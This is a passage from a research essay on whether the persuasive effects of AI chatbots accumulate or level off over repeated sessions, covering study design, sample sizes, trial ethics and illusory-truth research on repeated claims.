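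Opposing processes don't have to cancel the whole effect, though. Even with a half-life of 3 days, daily sessions in the model produce almost five times the effect of one session. Whether an effect accumulates depends on the relative strength of the processes involved, so identifying them isn't enough to predict the outcome. For example, Anvari and colleagues list self-fulfilling prophecies, in which people come to behave as others expect, as an effect that might accumulate when many people hold the same expectation. They also list them as an effect that people may counteract by going out of their way to prove the expectation wrong.

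Companies that run long experiments on their products have some relevant experience. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports the views of participants at a workshop for people who do this work. Most did not consider it a common problem for an effect to change direction between the short and the long run, but they agreed that its size can change enough to alter a decision. This is practitioners' opinion rather than a data set, and testing a button on a website is very different from studying a conversation about politics. It gives some reason to think that reversals are rare, but it does not justify estimating a cumulative effect by multiplying the effect of one session by the number of conversations.

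The most recent paper, *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026), challenges Abelson's calculation itself. It argues that his assumptions are unlikely to hold in psychological research and that small deviations from them can have large consequences, even without habituation or a similar process. In the baseball example, Abelson's figures put the share due to skill at 64% only if a player's luck on one turn is unrelated to his luck on any other. If his luck on any two turns in a season has a correlation of just .01, perhaps because of a lingering injury, less of it cancels out, and that share falls to about 21%.

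The paper also argues that a long-term effect can be smaller than the effect at a single point in time. In the simplest model, this can't happen when the effect is measured in points, because the total right after a session is never less than b. It can happen with a standardised effect, which is the difference between groups divided by the spread of individual scores. If news, friends and other events drive people's opinions further apart over the months, the same difference in points becomes a smaller standardised effect.

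Accumulation also depends on how many people a session affects, which a single-session average doesn't show. Funder and Ozer mention that a small average effect might come from a large change in a few people and none in everyone else. Suppose a 1-point average means that one person in ten moved by 10 points. If 10 points is also the ceiling, those people reach it in their first session and later sessions only replace what has faded, so the average never rises above 1 point. If everyone had moved by 1 point instead, and the effect had a 30-day half-life, daily sessions would have brought the average to 8.3 points.

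Small effects are also hard to measure accurately, and the model multiplies any error in the estimate. Funder and Ozer calculate that a study needs about 1,500 participants to distinguish a correlation of .05 from zero. If an experiment puts b at 0.1 points but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the total from daily sessions with a 30-day half-life and no ceiling could be anywhere from 0 to about 9 points. Sauer and Drummond (2020), in *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs*, agree that small effects can matter through repetition, but add a concern about construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. If half of a 1-point change is participants being polite to the researchers, the long-run total is 22 points rather than 44, and if all of it is politeness, the total is zero.

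## Why can a one-session study not detect accumulation or saturation, and what study could?

In the accumulation model, a 1-point effect from one session can lead to almost any long-run total, depending on what happens from the second session onwards. A one-session study ends before then, so researchers can't use it to predict the total.

### Three curves with the same first step

Suppose a chatbot argues for the same side of one issue every day. Let f(n) stand for the average change of opinion in a group of people right after their nth session, so that f(0) is the change in a control group that never hears the arguments. A one-session study measures the first step:

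single-dose estimate = f(1) − f(0)

Accumulation and saturation depend on how much the total changes with each session after the first, in steps such as f(2) − f(1) and f(20) − f(19). The total keeps growing as long as these steps stay above zero, and it levels off when they shrink to zero. Nobody in a one-session study goes past the first session, so the results are compatible with any later steps.

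On a graph of total change in opinion against number of sessions, three different curves can start at 0 and reach 1 point after one session. The first is a straight line, which gains another point with every session. The second levels off because each session adds half as much as the one before. The third rises and then falls because each session adds 0.1 points less than the one before. It peaks at 5.5 points after ten sessions, and from the twelfth session on, the chatbot puts people off and they move back towards their old opinion.

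| Curve | 0 sessions | 1 session | 5 sessions | 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Levelling off | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Rising, then falling | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A one-session study fills in only the columns for 0 and 1 sessions, where all three rows are the same. Adding a group with 20 sessions would help a lot, but the results could still mislead. If the true curve rises and then falls, people with one session and people with 20 would both have moved by 1 point. Researchers might conclude that the effect saturates after one conversation, even though it had grown to more than five times that size before falling back to 1 point.

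### Why the usual remedies don't work

Enrolling 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would make the estimate of the first step about ten times as precise, but all three curves would still pass through it.

A follow-up survey, such as the one by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, measures how the effect of one session decays. This helps estimate r, the share of the effect that survives between sessions in the model, but it doesn't show whether b, the gain per session, stays the same. Teng and colleagues write that longer studies should establish whether effects persist, strengthen or weaken over months or years of exposure to AI. Those studies would have to keep exposing participants to AI, because a later survey after one session would only track the decay of that session's effect for longer.

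Researchers can also vary how much people talk with an AI system within one session. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment with people who believed a conspiracy theory. After a conversation with an AI system, their belief fell by 14.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. When the AI system gave only one tailored reply, belief fell by about 11.8 points. Relative to the control group, the single reply had nearly four-fifths of the effect of the whole conversation.

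Most of the effect within a session came from very little conversation, but a second session a week later might still add a good deal. By then some of the change may have worn off, or the person may have thought of new objections that the AI system could answer.

Turns within a session can also differ from repeated sessions because the chatbot's position can change during a conversation. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement about it. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs during the conversation. A chatbot that shifts like this probably argues less forcefully in its last reply than in its first. But if it keeps no memory between sessions, it starts the next one from its original position, so an effect that weakens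 over ten turns won't necessarily weaken over ten sessions.

The strength of an AI's behaviour is another kind of dose, separate from the number of sessions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users, and found that users' attachment peaked at a moderate strength. That dose-response curve doesn't show how attachment would change over repeated sessions at the same strength.

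### Participants who already use chatbots

A one-session study may not even measure the effect of a first conversation, because participants may have had relevant conversations before it began. Political scientists call such earlier exposure pretreatment. Gaines and Kuklinski pointed out in 2011 that an experiment on pretreated people estimates the average effect of additional treatment. Someone who has already had 300 relevant sessions contributes f(301) − f(300) to the result, although the researchers may describe the result as the effect of a first conversation.

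Pew Research Center found that only about half of American adults use chatbots, so an experiment may well mix newcomers with experienced users. Suppose half the participants are new to chatbots and gain 1 point from a session, while the other half have nearly levelled off and gain 0.2 points. The average gain is 0.6 points, which matches neither group.

If all participants' opinions had levelled off before the study, the experiment would find no effect, because chatbots had already changed those opinions. Druckman and Leeper noted in 2012 that few researchers had empirically investigated such prior exposure, known as pretreatment, despite its potentially serious consequences.

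Prior exposure is a smaller problem for a persuasion study if few participants have ever discussed its topic with a chatbot. It is a much bigger problem for a study of trust in chatbots, or of the effects of constant agreement, because almost any earlier conversation could have contributed to what the study measures.

One possible check is to compare experienced users with newcomers. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on people's progress towards their goals did not vary significantly with how often they used generative AI. The paper suggests that the effect therefore doesn't depend strongly on prior experience. This evidence is weak because only 107 people were in the chatbot group and the estimated effect was larger, though not significantly, in frequent users.

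Experienced users also differ from newcomers in other ways. For example, they tend to be younger, so if they responded less to a chatbot, the reason could be their age rather than their earlier conversations.

### Are one-session results too high or too low?

Participants in an experiment have to read what the chatbot writes to get paid, while people outside one can close the window. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that brief conversations raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. It also warns that such engagement may be hard to achieve at scale outside a paid survey.

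Older research on the news provides some evidence for this concern. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* compares what people learned about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in a survey experiment and from actual media coverage. Outside the experiment, the only people who learned roughly as much as its participants were those whose preferred news source had carried the facts and those who had been unsure of the facts from the start.

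Novelty could also inflate the results if people pay more attention to a chatbot's arguments the first time than the tenth. This is probably less of a problem than it was a few years ago, because many participants already use chatbots. The concern is also weaker for people who ask a chatbot their own questions, since they presumably want to read the answers.

A one-session study gives users no chance to build trust in a chatbot over time. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which covers a single shopping session, acknowledges that repeated use could make a chatbot more persuasive by building trust, or could make customers more sceptical.

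A first session can be misleading, as a five-day study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues shows. In the study, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot every day. For some participants, the chatbot used personal details from an earlier survey. After the first session, these people were less receptive to its advice than the control group, whose chatbot had no information about them. The gap was 0.39 scale points and narrowed by about 0.05 points per session, to roughly 0.19 by the fifth, so a study that ended after one day would have measured it only at its widest.

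These errors have no general correction. The estimate from a paid political conversation is probably too high for an ordinary chat in which politics comes up, because the effect depends so much on attention. For a chatbot that someone has relied on for a year, the estimate could be too high or too low. Even a perfectly realistic estimate of the first step would leave all the later steps unknown.

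### A trial with 0, 1, 5 and 20 sessions

To trace the curve, researchers have to randomise the number of sessions. Suppose they recruit people to chat with an AI system for ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, which makes 20 sessions. In an active session, the chatbot argues for one side of a policy issue. In a neutral session, it talks about something unrelated, such as cooking or travel. A computer assigns each person to one of four groups:

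| Group | Neutral sessions | Active sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | days 1 to 20 | none |
| 1 | days 1 to 19 | day 20 |
| 5 | days 1 to 15 | days 16 to 20 |
| 20 | none | days 1 to 20 |

Everyone rates the policy before the first day, on the day after the last session, and again four weeks later.

The neutral sessions keep the groups comparable. Without them, people in the 20-session group would spend more time with the chatbot, answer more questions and earn more money than everyone else, and any of these differences could affect their ratings. But the neutral sessions also let people get used to the chatbot and perhaps come to trust it. Someone in the 1-session group hears its political arguments only after 19 friendly chats about other things. The trial would therefore show how the effects of the arguments add up, but not how much ordinary use makes people easier to persuade. To measure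 that, the researchers could add a group that does puzzles instead of the neutral chats.

The active sessions come at the end so that everyone who has any waits the same time before the first follow-up rating. If people in the 1-session group heard the arguments on day 1, the effect would have four weeks to fade, and additional sessions would look more powerful than they are. The closest existing comparison has this problem. Kirk and colleagues compared a month of weekday chats with a single session, but measured some outcomes immediately after the month of chats and five weeks after the single session. They also did not randomise people between the two.

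Holding the five active sessions on consecutive weekdays also spaces them the same way as the 20 sessions. If the five were spread over the month, the two conditions would differ in both the number of sessions and the time between them. A separate group could have five sessions a few days apart, to test how much spacing matters.

*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which AI systems try to persuade people, includes persuasion measurements from every session. The paper describing it criticises the common practice of treating attitude change as a single end-point. Daily ratings would also help in this trial because they could show a peak between the fifth and twentieth sessions, but they can't replace the comparison groups.

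In the study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over the five days, whether or not it was personalised. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure, and they may well be right. But everyone had five sessions and the topic changed daily, so the topics or growing familiarity with the questions could also explain some of the increase.

The rating after four weeks would show whether the effect of 20 sessions lasts longer than the effect of one. The researchers could then give half of each group one more session, with arguments they hadn't heard. This session would help explain why ratings in the 20-session group had stopped changing, if they had done so before the trial ended. If the ratings started changing again, people had probably become habituated to the old arguments. If they didn't, people had more likely reached the limit of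 what the chatbot could change.

### How many people the trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² ÷ difference²

The spread is the standard deviation of people's ratings, and the difference is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists, which is called 80% power.

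For a 2-point difference and a spread of 25 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 625 ÷ 4, or about 2,450 people per group. The researchers can reduce this number by adjusting for the ratings from before the trial. If these have a correlation of 0.8 with the final ratings, they account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance. That leaves 36% as noise, so about 880 people per group are enough.

Some people will also drop out. About 10% did in the five-day study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, as did about 9% of those who started chatting in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. If 10% drop out, the trial has to start with about 980 people per group, or 3,900 in total. As with follow-up surveys, the researchers can check their results by assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind. *Just the Facts* did this for 26 people who quit after starting the chat.

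Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a standardised effect of 0.30. A 2-point difference with a standard deviation of 25 is a standardised effect of only 0.08.

Testing whether the curve bends takes more people than testing whether two groups differ, because the researchers have to compare one difference with another, and both contain error. Suppose the first session adds 2 points and the second adds 1, and a trial has groups with zero, one and two sessions. The quantity to test is

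(f(2) − f(1)) − (f(1) − f(0)) = f(2) − 2 × f(1) + f(0)

The average of the one-session group counts twice, so its error variance counts four times. Adding the other two groups gives six units of error variance, compared with two in a simple comparison, so the trial needs three times as many people. The bend is only 1 point, half the size of the first step, and halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The trial therefore needs twelve times as many people per group as before, or about 10,600 even with the initial ratings.

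Spacing the groups further apart in number of sessions helps. If the first session adds 2 points and each of the next four adds 1, researchers can compare the first session's effect with the average effect of the next four. This comparison needs about 4,600 people per group, which is still five times the original number.

Very different curves are much easier to tell apart. If every session added 2 points, people with 20 sessions would be 30 points ahead of people with five, and a few dozen participants would be enough to detect the difference.

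Saturation is harder to establish, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. With 880 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between five and 20 sessions would extend about 1.4 points either way. If both groups had the same average result, the researchers could conclude that the 15 extra sessions had added at most about 1.4 points, or less than 0.1 per session. If the first session had added 2 points, that would be strong evidence that the effect was levelling off.

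### Why not compare heavy users with light users?

Letting people use a chatbot as they please and comparing heavy users with light users would be much cheaper, but the chatbot might not be the cause of any differences between them, because people have reasons for how much they use it. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so heavy users would be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot had no effect on them. People who already share the chatbot's politics may enjoy talking to it and so use it more, in which case heavy users would agree with it more even if it never persuaded anyone.

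The bias can also hide a real effect. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, people chose how long to talk to the chatbot, and took 22 minutes on average. Session length had a correlation of only .09 with their later progress, and the number of messages a correlation of .01. Longer sessions might still have helped, because people who found their goals difficult may have talked longer and made less progress, which would lower the correlations. The paper rightly says that these figures don't establish a dose-response relationship.

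Self-selection can return even in a randomised trial if the analysis groups people by how many sessions they attended. People assigned to 20 sessions who attend only 12 may have skipped the rest because they were busy, bored or irritated by the chatbot, so they may not be comparable to people assigned to 12 sessions. The main analysis should therefore compare people by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how many sessions they attended. This usually understates the effect of attending every session, but it keeps the groups comparable.

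Choice also matters because a chatbot may affect people who want to use it differently from people who don't. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Before the trial began, they stated whether they would choose an AI system as a conversation partner for personal issues. Asking this kind of question lets researchers estimate the effect separately for each group while still randomising participants. If the effects differ as the title states, an average over everyone will be wrong for both groups.

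An encouragement design is a compromise between assigning people a number of sessions and only observing them. Researchers randomly choose some people to encourage, for example with reminders or a free subscription, and everyone then decides how much to use the chatbot. Suppose people who get reminders average 12 sessions a month and the others average 8, and their average opinions end up 0.4 points apart. Dividing 0.4 by the 4 extra sessions gives 0.1 points per session.

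This result applies only to people who changed their use because of the reminders, and it assumes that the reminders affect opinions only by adding sessions. It also gives only the average slope between two levels of use, not the shape of the curve, so the researchers would need several strengths of encouragement to look for levelling off. Because the difference between the groups is so small, detecting 0.4 points would take about 22,000 people per group, even with good initial ratings. A company with millions of users could do this far more easily than a university.

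Trials are unlikely to assign people a number of sessions for several years, so researchers studying effects over that long will probably have to rely on records of ordinary use, where exposure varies over time. Suppose a lonely week leads someone to use a chatbot more, the chats then change how lonely she feels, and that affects how much she uses it the following week. If researchers ignore her loneliness, they may mistake its effects for the chatbot's. But if they adjust for it in an ordinary regression, they may remove part of the chatbot's effect, because some of that effect comes from changing how lonely she feels.

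Marginal structural models are one way to deal with this. For each week, researchers estimate how likely each person was to use the chatbot as much as they did, given their earlier use and earlier loneliness. They give more weight to people whose use was unlikely. For example, someone who was very lonely but hardly used the chatbot counts for more, because the data contain few people like them. After weighting, earlier loneliness no longer predicts use, so the researchers can compare different histories of use more fairly.

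The method works only if the researchers have recorded everything important that affects both use and the outcome. If they don't know that someone lost her job in March, they can't correct for it. Such models are most useful for extending a trial's results to longer periods, and it would be reassuring if their estimates for the first month were similar to the trial's.

### Cost and ethics

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, 20 ten-minute sessions cost £40 per person, and the trial with 3,900 people would cost about £157,000 in wages, before any bonuses, follow-up surveys or recruitment fees. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions that took 26 minutes on average, including the questions. With that pay and session length, the same trial would cost about $680,000. The version with 4,600 people per group, which could detect a moderate bend in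 the curve, would cost over £800,000 even at the lower rate. A leading AI company could easily afford these sums, which are large for an academic study.

Researchers can expect a one-session experiment to cause a small change of opinion that mostly fades, but this trial would test whether repetition causes a large and lasting one, which raises an ethical problem. They could reduce the risk by choosing an issue on which a change of opinion does little harm, or by having the chatbot argue for something true that many people doubt. They could also check the daily ratings and stop the trial if opinions changed much more than expected. Topics such as self-harm or a participant's marriage would be poor choices for a first trial, although they are among those where cumulative influence could matter most.

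Earlier trials used several useful safeguards. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end any conversation and report harm, weekly debriefs, and a longer explanation at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues first ran a two-day pilot with 119 people. They found that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main study. They also let participants ask to have their data permanently deleted.

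The last rating creates a conflict that these safeguards don't resolve. If the researchers explain on day 20 that the chatbot had been trying to persuade people, this may undo some of the effect, and the rating four weeks later will no longer measure how the effect fades by itself. If they wait, some participants will spend a month with opinions that they don't know came from an experiment. The delay would be more acceptable if participants agreed at the start to learn the full purpose only after the final survey, and if the study avoided issues they were about to vote on.

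## Does hearing a claim again and again keep making it more believable?

A chatbot trial with several doses would be expensive, but psychologists have run cheaper experiments on a simpler kind of influence, repetition. They show people a statement once, a few times or dozens of times, without giving any reason to believe it, and later ask how true it seems. People tend to judge a repeated statement as truer than a new one, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Some of these experiments vary the number of repetitions, so they provide part of a dose-response curve.

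### The basic finding

Hasher and colleagues first reported the effect in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes their experiment. Participants judged the truth of plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In the later sessions, half of the statements were new and half were repeated. Ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, and rose as much for the false ones as for the true ones.

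In a newer experiment, reported in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) showed 160 people 30 statements about health for six seconds each. Participants then rated these and 30 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The repeated statements averaged 60.5 and the new ones 56.8. People were also slightly more willing to share the repeated statements, apparently because they thought them more accurate. Truth had a much larger effect than repetition, with true statements scoring about 34 points higher than false ones.

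### Why a repeated claim seems truer

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind handles information. People read a sentence more easily the second time. Ease is a reasonable sign of truth in everyday life, because people usually hear the one correct version of a fact more often than any particular wrong version. They learn to rely on ease, and then mistake the ease of rereading a claim for a sign that it is correct. In support of this account, people also rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read, even if they haven't seen the statements before.

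Unkelbach and Rom proposed a second explanation, the referential theory, in which repetition strengthens the connections between ideas in memory. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023) illustrates it with the statement that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. A reader may already connect the highway with roads, but not with "longest" or "in the world". Reading the statement creates those links, so its parts fit together better the next time the reader sees it.

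The two explanations are compatible, because better-connected ideas may make a repeated statement easier to process. Both can apply when a claim is reworded, as long as its meaning stays the same. Hassan and Barber argue that both also fit with belief increasing less at each repetition. In research on habituation, neurons respond less each time a stimulus is repeated, and the drop gets smaller each time. If processing gets easier in the same pattern, the tenth reading should add less to belief than the second.

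### How much one repetition adds

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found that repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). This estimate is corrected for small-study effects. Small studies with weak results were scarce, probably in part because researchers hadn't published them, so the uncorrected average would be too high.

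Ye and colleagues left out every study in which people saw a statement more than once before the test. Their estimate, which combines 182 studies, is therefore the effect of a single repetition, and it doesn't show how belief changes with further repetitions.

In studies where people rated claims immediately after first exposure, the effect was 0.46. It was 0.33 when the rating came later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. Although the effect was smallest after the longest delay, the only statistically significant difference was that it was smaller later the same day than within a week, which is the opposite of what fading would produce. Studies with different delays also tend to differ in their tasks and materials, so comparing them is a poor way to measure fading.

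*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) directly tested the effect of delay. British participants sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of some of them, mixed with new ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They returned after a day, a week and a month to rate other statements from the original set, each time mixed with new ones. The analysis covered 567 people. The table shows how much higher they rated repeated statements than new ones, and the half-life that each drop implies, counting a month as 30 days.

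| Delay | Gain from repetition | Share of the immediate gain | Half-life since the previous rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 points | 100% | – |
| 1 day | 0.39 points | 57% | 1.2 days |
| 1 week | 0.27 points | 40% | 11 days |
| 1 month | 0.14 points | 21% | 24 days |

The half-life of the gain grows with the delay, as it did across the follow-ups of AI persuasion. Here the same people did the same task every time, so the increase is much more likely to be real, meaning that part of the gain fades quickly and the rest slowly.

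Henderson and colleagues found that the effect of repetition had shrunk by 43% the next day, an interval the AI follow-ups didn't measure. The effect of a chatbot's arguments may fade less. About 39% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, compared with 21% of the effect of repetition, so a change of opinion that comes with reasons may last longer than a feeling of familiarity.

### Up to 27 showings

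Hassan and Barber wanted to know what happens after the first few repetitions, because almost all earlier studies had used three or fewer. In their first experiment, American participants saw 50 little-known trivia statements, such as the claim that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days. Each statement appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times in a random sequence of 250 screens, and participants rated how interesting they found it each time. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and 50 new ones from 1 to 6. All the statements were true, so that nobody would leave with a false belief.

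The second experiment used fewer statements and showed each one, nine, 18 or 27 times, which took 440 screens and over an hour. The analyses covered 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second.

| Times shown | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
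| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In both experiments a single showing produced the largest step, and Hassan and Barber concluded that belief rises logarithmically with repetition. If n is the number of showings and c is a constant,

gain = c × ln(1 + n)

The formula adds 1 to the number of showings because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. For one showing, ln(2) is 0.69, and for 27 showings, ln(28) is 3.33. So 27 showings should produce about 4.8 times the gain of one, rather than the 27 times that simple multiplication would give.

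The average ratings in the table level off even faster than that. In the second experiment, one showing raised the rating by 0.62 points and 27 showings raised it by 1.23, only about twice as much. A gain of 4.8 times 0.62 would have taken the average to 6.6, above the scale's maximum of 6.

Hassan and Barber tested whether each participant's truth ratings correlated more strongly with the number of times a claim was shown or with the logarithm of that number. In the second experiment, the average correlation was .47 for the number and .56 for the logarithm. That is good evidence against a straight line, but a curve that levels off completely might fit better than either, and the test didn't include one. The ratings after nine, 18 and 27 showings did not differ significantly, and Hassan and Barber say that repetition may have stopped having an effect after nine.

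Hassan and Barber's figure for one showing may also be too high. Henderson and colleagues, with about ten times as many participants, found a gain of only 0.27 points after a week, on a slightly longer rating scale. If one showing had added about 0.26 points in Hassan and Barber's second experiment, the result for 27 showings would have matched the formula. But the first showing added more than 0.5 points in both of their experiments, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

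The bigger limitation for studying cumulative influence is that all 27 showings came in one sitting, which makes the study comparable to a single chatbot session with a lot of repetition. By the end of an hour of trivia, many participants had probably stopped paying much attention.

### Two weeks of text messages

In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel sent American volunteers five text messages a day for 15 days. Each message contained a trivia statement, and the volunteers replied with a rating of how interesting it was. The next day, 435 of them rated the truth of the statements from 1 to 6 in a survey. Counting the survey, they saw each of the ten main statements one, two, four, eight or 16 times.

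Belief kept rising up to 16 views, and again a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line. Each doubling of the number of views added about 0.25 points, so people rated a statement about 1 point higher after 16 views than after one. (Fazio and colleagues describe the 0.25 points as the gain per unit of the natural logarithm, which would make the total 0.7 points. The way they coded the number of views implies a gain per doubling.)

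The survey counts as a view, so someone who had received n texts had seen the statement 1 + n times, which makes the formula the same as Hassan and Barber's. On this curve, 15 texts have four times the effect of one. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, nine showings had less than twice the effect of one, although the formula predicts 3.3 times. Later exposures may count for more when they come on different days, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

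Fazio and colleagues also varied the spacing between repetitions. Among the statements people saw four times, for example, one arrived every four days and another on consecutive days just before the survey. Belief rose equally for both. Henderson and colleagues saw much of the effect disappear within days, so the more recent messages should have had an advantage. Fazio and colleagues suggest that spaced repetitions may be more powerful and that recency cancelled this out, but their design can't separate the two effects.

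To find out why the gains shrink, Fazio and colleagues built a simple computer model of memory that stores an imperfect copy of a statement each time it appears. When a statement comes up for rating, the model compares it with all the stored copies. The more good matches there are, the more familiar and true the model rates the statement. The model couldn't reproduce people's ratings when all the copies were of equal quality. It did much better when each repetition left a poorer copy than the one before, as might happen if people pay less attention to what they have already read. Fazio and colleagues say other mechanisms might produce the same curve.

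If inattention is the cause, the flattening is habituation rather than saturation, and something that renewed people's attention might start the gains again.

Repeated text messages can affect moral judgments as well as belief in trivia. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted 607 American adults news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants judged the wrongdoing they had read about repeatedly to be less unethical than wrongdoing that was new to them.

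### When people judge the claim first

How much repetition makes a claim more believable depends heavily on what people do when they first meet it. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 in studies where participants only read or listened to statements, and 0.42 where they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was. Where participants first had to judge whether each statement was true, the effect was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) reports the same contrast both in settings with little advertising and in settings with a lot of it.

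An older result seems to contradict the logarithmic curve. Arkes and colleagues (1991) had people judge statements in six sessions and found no significant gains after the second. Fazio and colleagues point out that those participants rated truth every time, which could have made them rely less on familiarity. This protection may be short-lived, since Ye and colleagues cite research in which it disappeared after about two days.

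General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, whether given before the first exposure or before the test. Specific information about a statement worked much better. When researchers indicated at the first exposure that a particular statement was false, for instance through a correction or an unreliable source, people later rated it slightly less true than new statements. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, but only five of the results Ye and colleagues collected involved them.

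Riesthuis and Woods found that recognising a statement as an opinion has a similar effect. In their first experiment, 181 people sorted statements into facts and opinions before rating their truth. Repetition raised the ratings of true factual statements by 0.16 points on a 7-point scale and of false ones by 0.49. It had no effect on ratings of opinions, such as the claim that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s. For opinions that people had correctly recognised as such, repetition lowered the ratings by 0.21 points.

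But when participants in a later experiment only sorted statements by topic, repetition made all of them seem truer, including political opinions. Repeating an opinion seems to affect people less if they have already noticed that it is an opinion.

Repetition can make even obviously false claims more believable. Some earlier studies found no effect for extremely implausible statements, such as the claim that the earth is a perfect square. But Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, concluded from a simulation and an experiment that repetition increases belief in all statements. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, also report an increase for highly implausible ones. A rating scale can hide such an increase, because someone who finds a claim absurd may give it the lowest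 rating both times, even if it seems slightly less absurd the second time. People whose ratings rise only near the bottom of the scale are still far from believing the claim.

### When repetition looks like persuasion

Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback that used a claim with an obvious motive behind it, unlike trivia about giraffes. Participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, which gives small loans to poor people. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times.

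Koch and Zerback separated two opposing effects of repetition. It made the statement more believable in itself, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them. That suspicion led to reactance, and readers trusted the speaker and believed the statement less. If the second effect grows faster than the first, belief will rise and then fall.

In an earlier experiment on election slogans, *Wiederholung und Wahrheit*, Koch and Zerback found a hint that credibility rises with repetition and then falls. Repetition made a slogan more credible only to people who already knew something about the topic. It's hard to say how many repetitions it might take for a decline to begin. Hassan and Barber found no decline up to 27, but they cite a meta-analysis in which people's liking for a repeated stimulus grew until about 62 exposures and then fell. Belief might peak at a similar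 point, or much earlier when the speaker has something to gain. Repeated advertising is a closer test of the effect of such a motive, because the advertiser's motive is plain.

Koch (2017), in *A repetition-frequency-model of persuasive communication*, criticizes most media researchers for showing people a stimulus only once and assuming, openly or not, that repeated exposure would work in much the same way. The same criticism applies to most experiments on AI persuasion.

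### What carries over to a chatbot

None of the repetition experiments described here used a chatbot. Ye and colleagues list the materials used in the studies they combined, which include trivia, news headlines, conspiracy theories, advertisements and meaningless sentences, but not AI-generated text. Applying the findings to chatbots is therefore an inference from other kinds of text.

Chatbots rarely repeat themselves word for word, but repeating a claim in different words probably still makes it more believable. In the results that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect of repetition was 0.63 when the second version was a paraphrase and 0.36 when the wording was identical. The difference was not significant, and only 16 of the 366 results involved paraphrases, so there is no good evidence that paraphrasing strengthens the effect, but it clearly doesn't remove it. If the gains from repetition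 shrink because people stop paying attention to familiar sentences, new wording might keep the gains going for longer. A text-message study could test this by sending half of the participants the same sentence every day and the other half a daily paraphrase.

It matters more, I would guess from these results, whether the user is thinking about the truth of what she reads.

Suppose she asks a chatbot whether facial recognition reduces crime. She is judging the claim, and in the experiments, once people had judged a claim, repeating it added little. If she instead asks for help with a letter to the council, and the reply mentions in passing that the cameras have cut crime, she reads the claim without judging it, much as Hassan and Barber's participants read about giraffes. Because people often use generative AI to write and edit, repetition may have more influence through passing remarks in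 everyday tasks than through debates.

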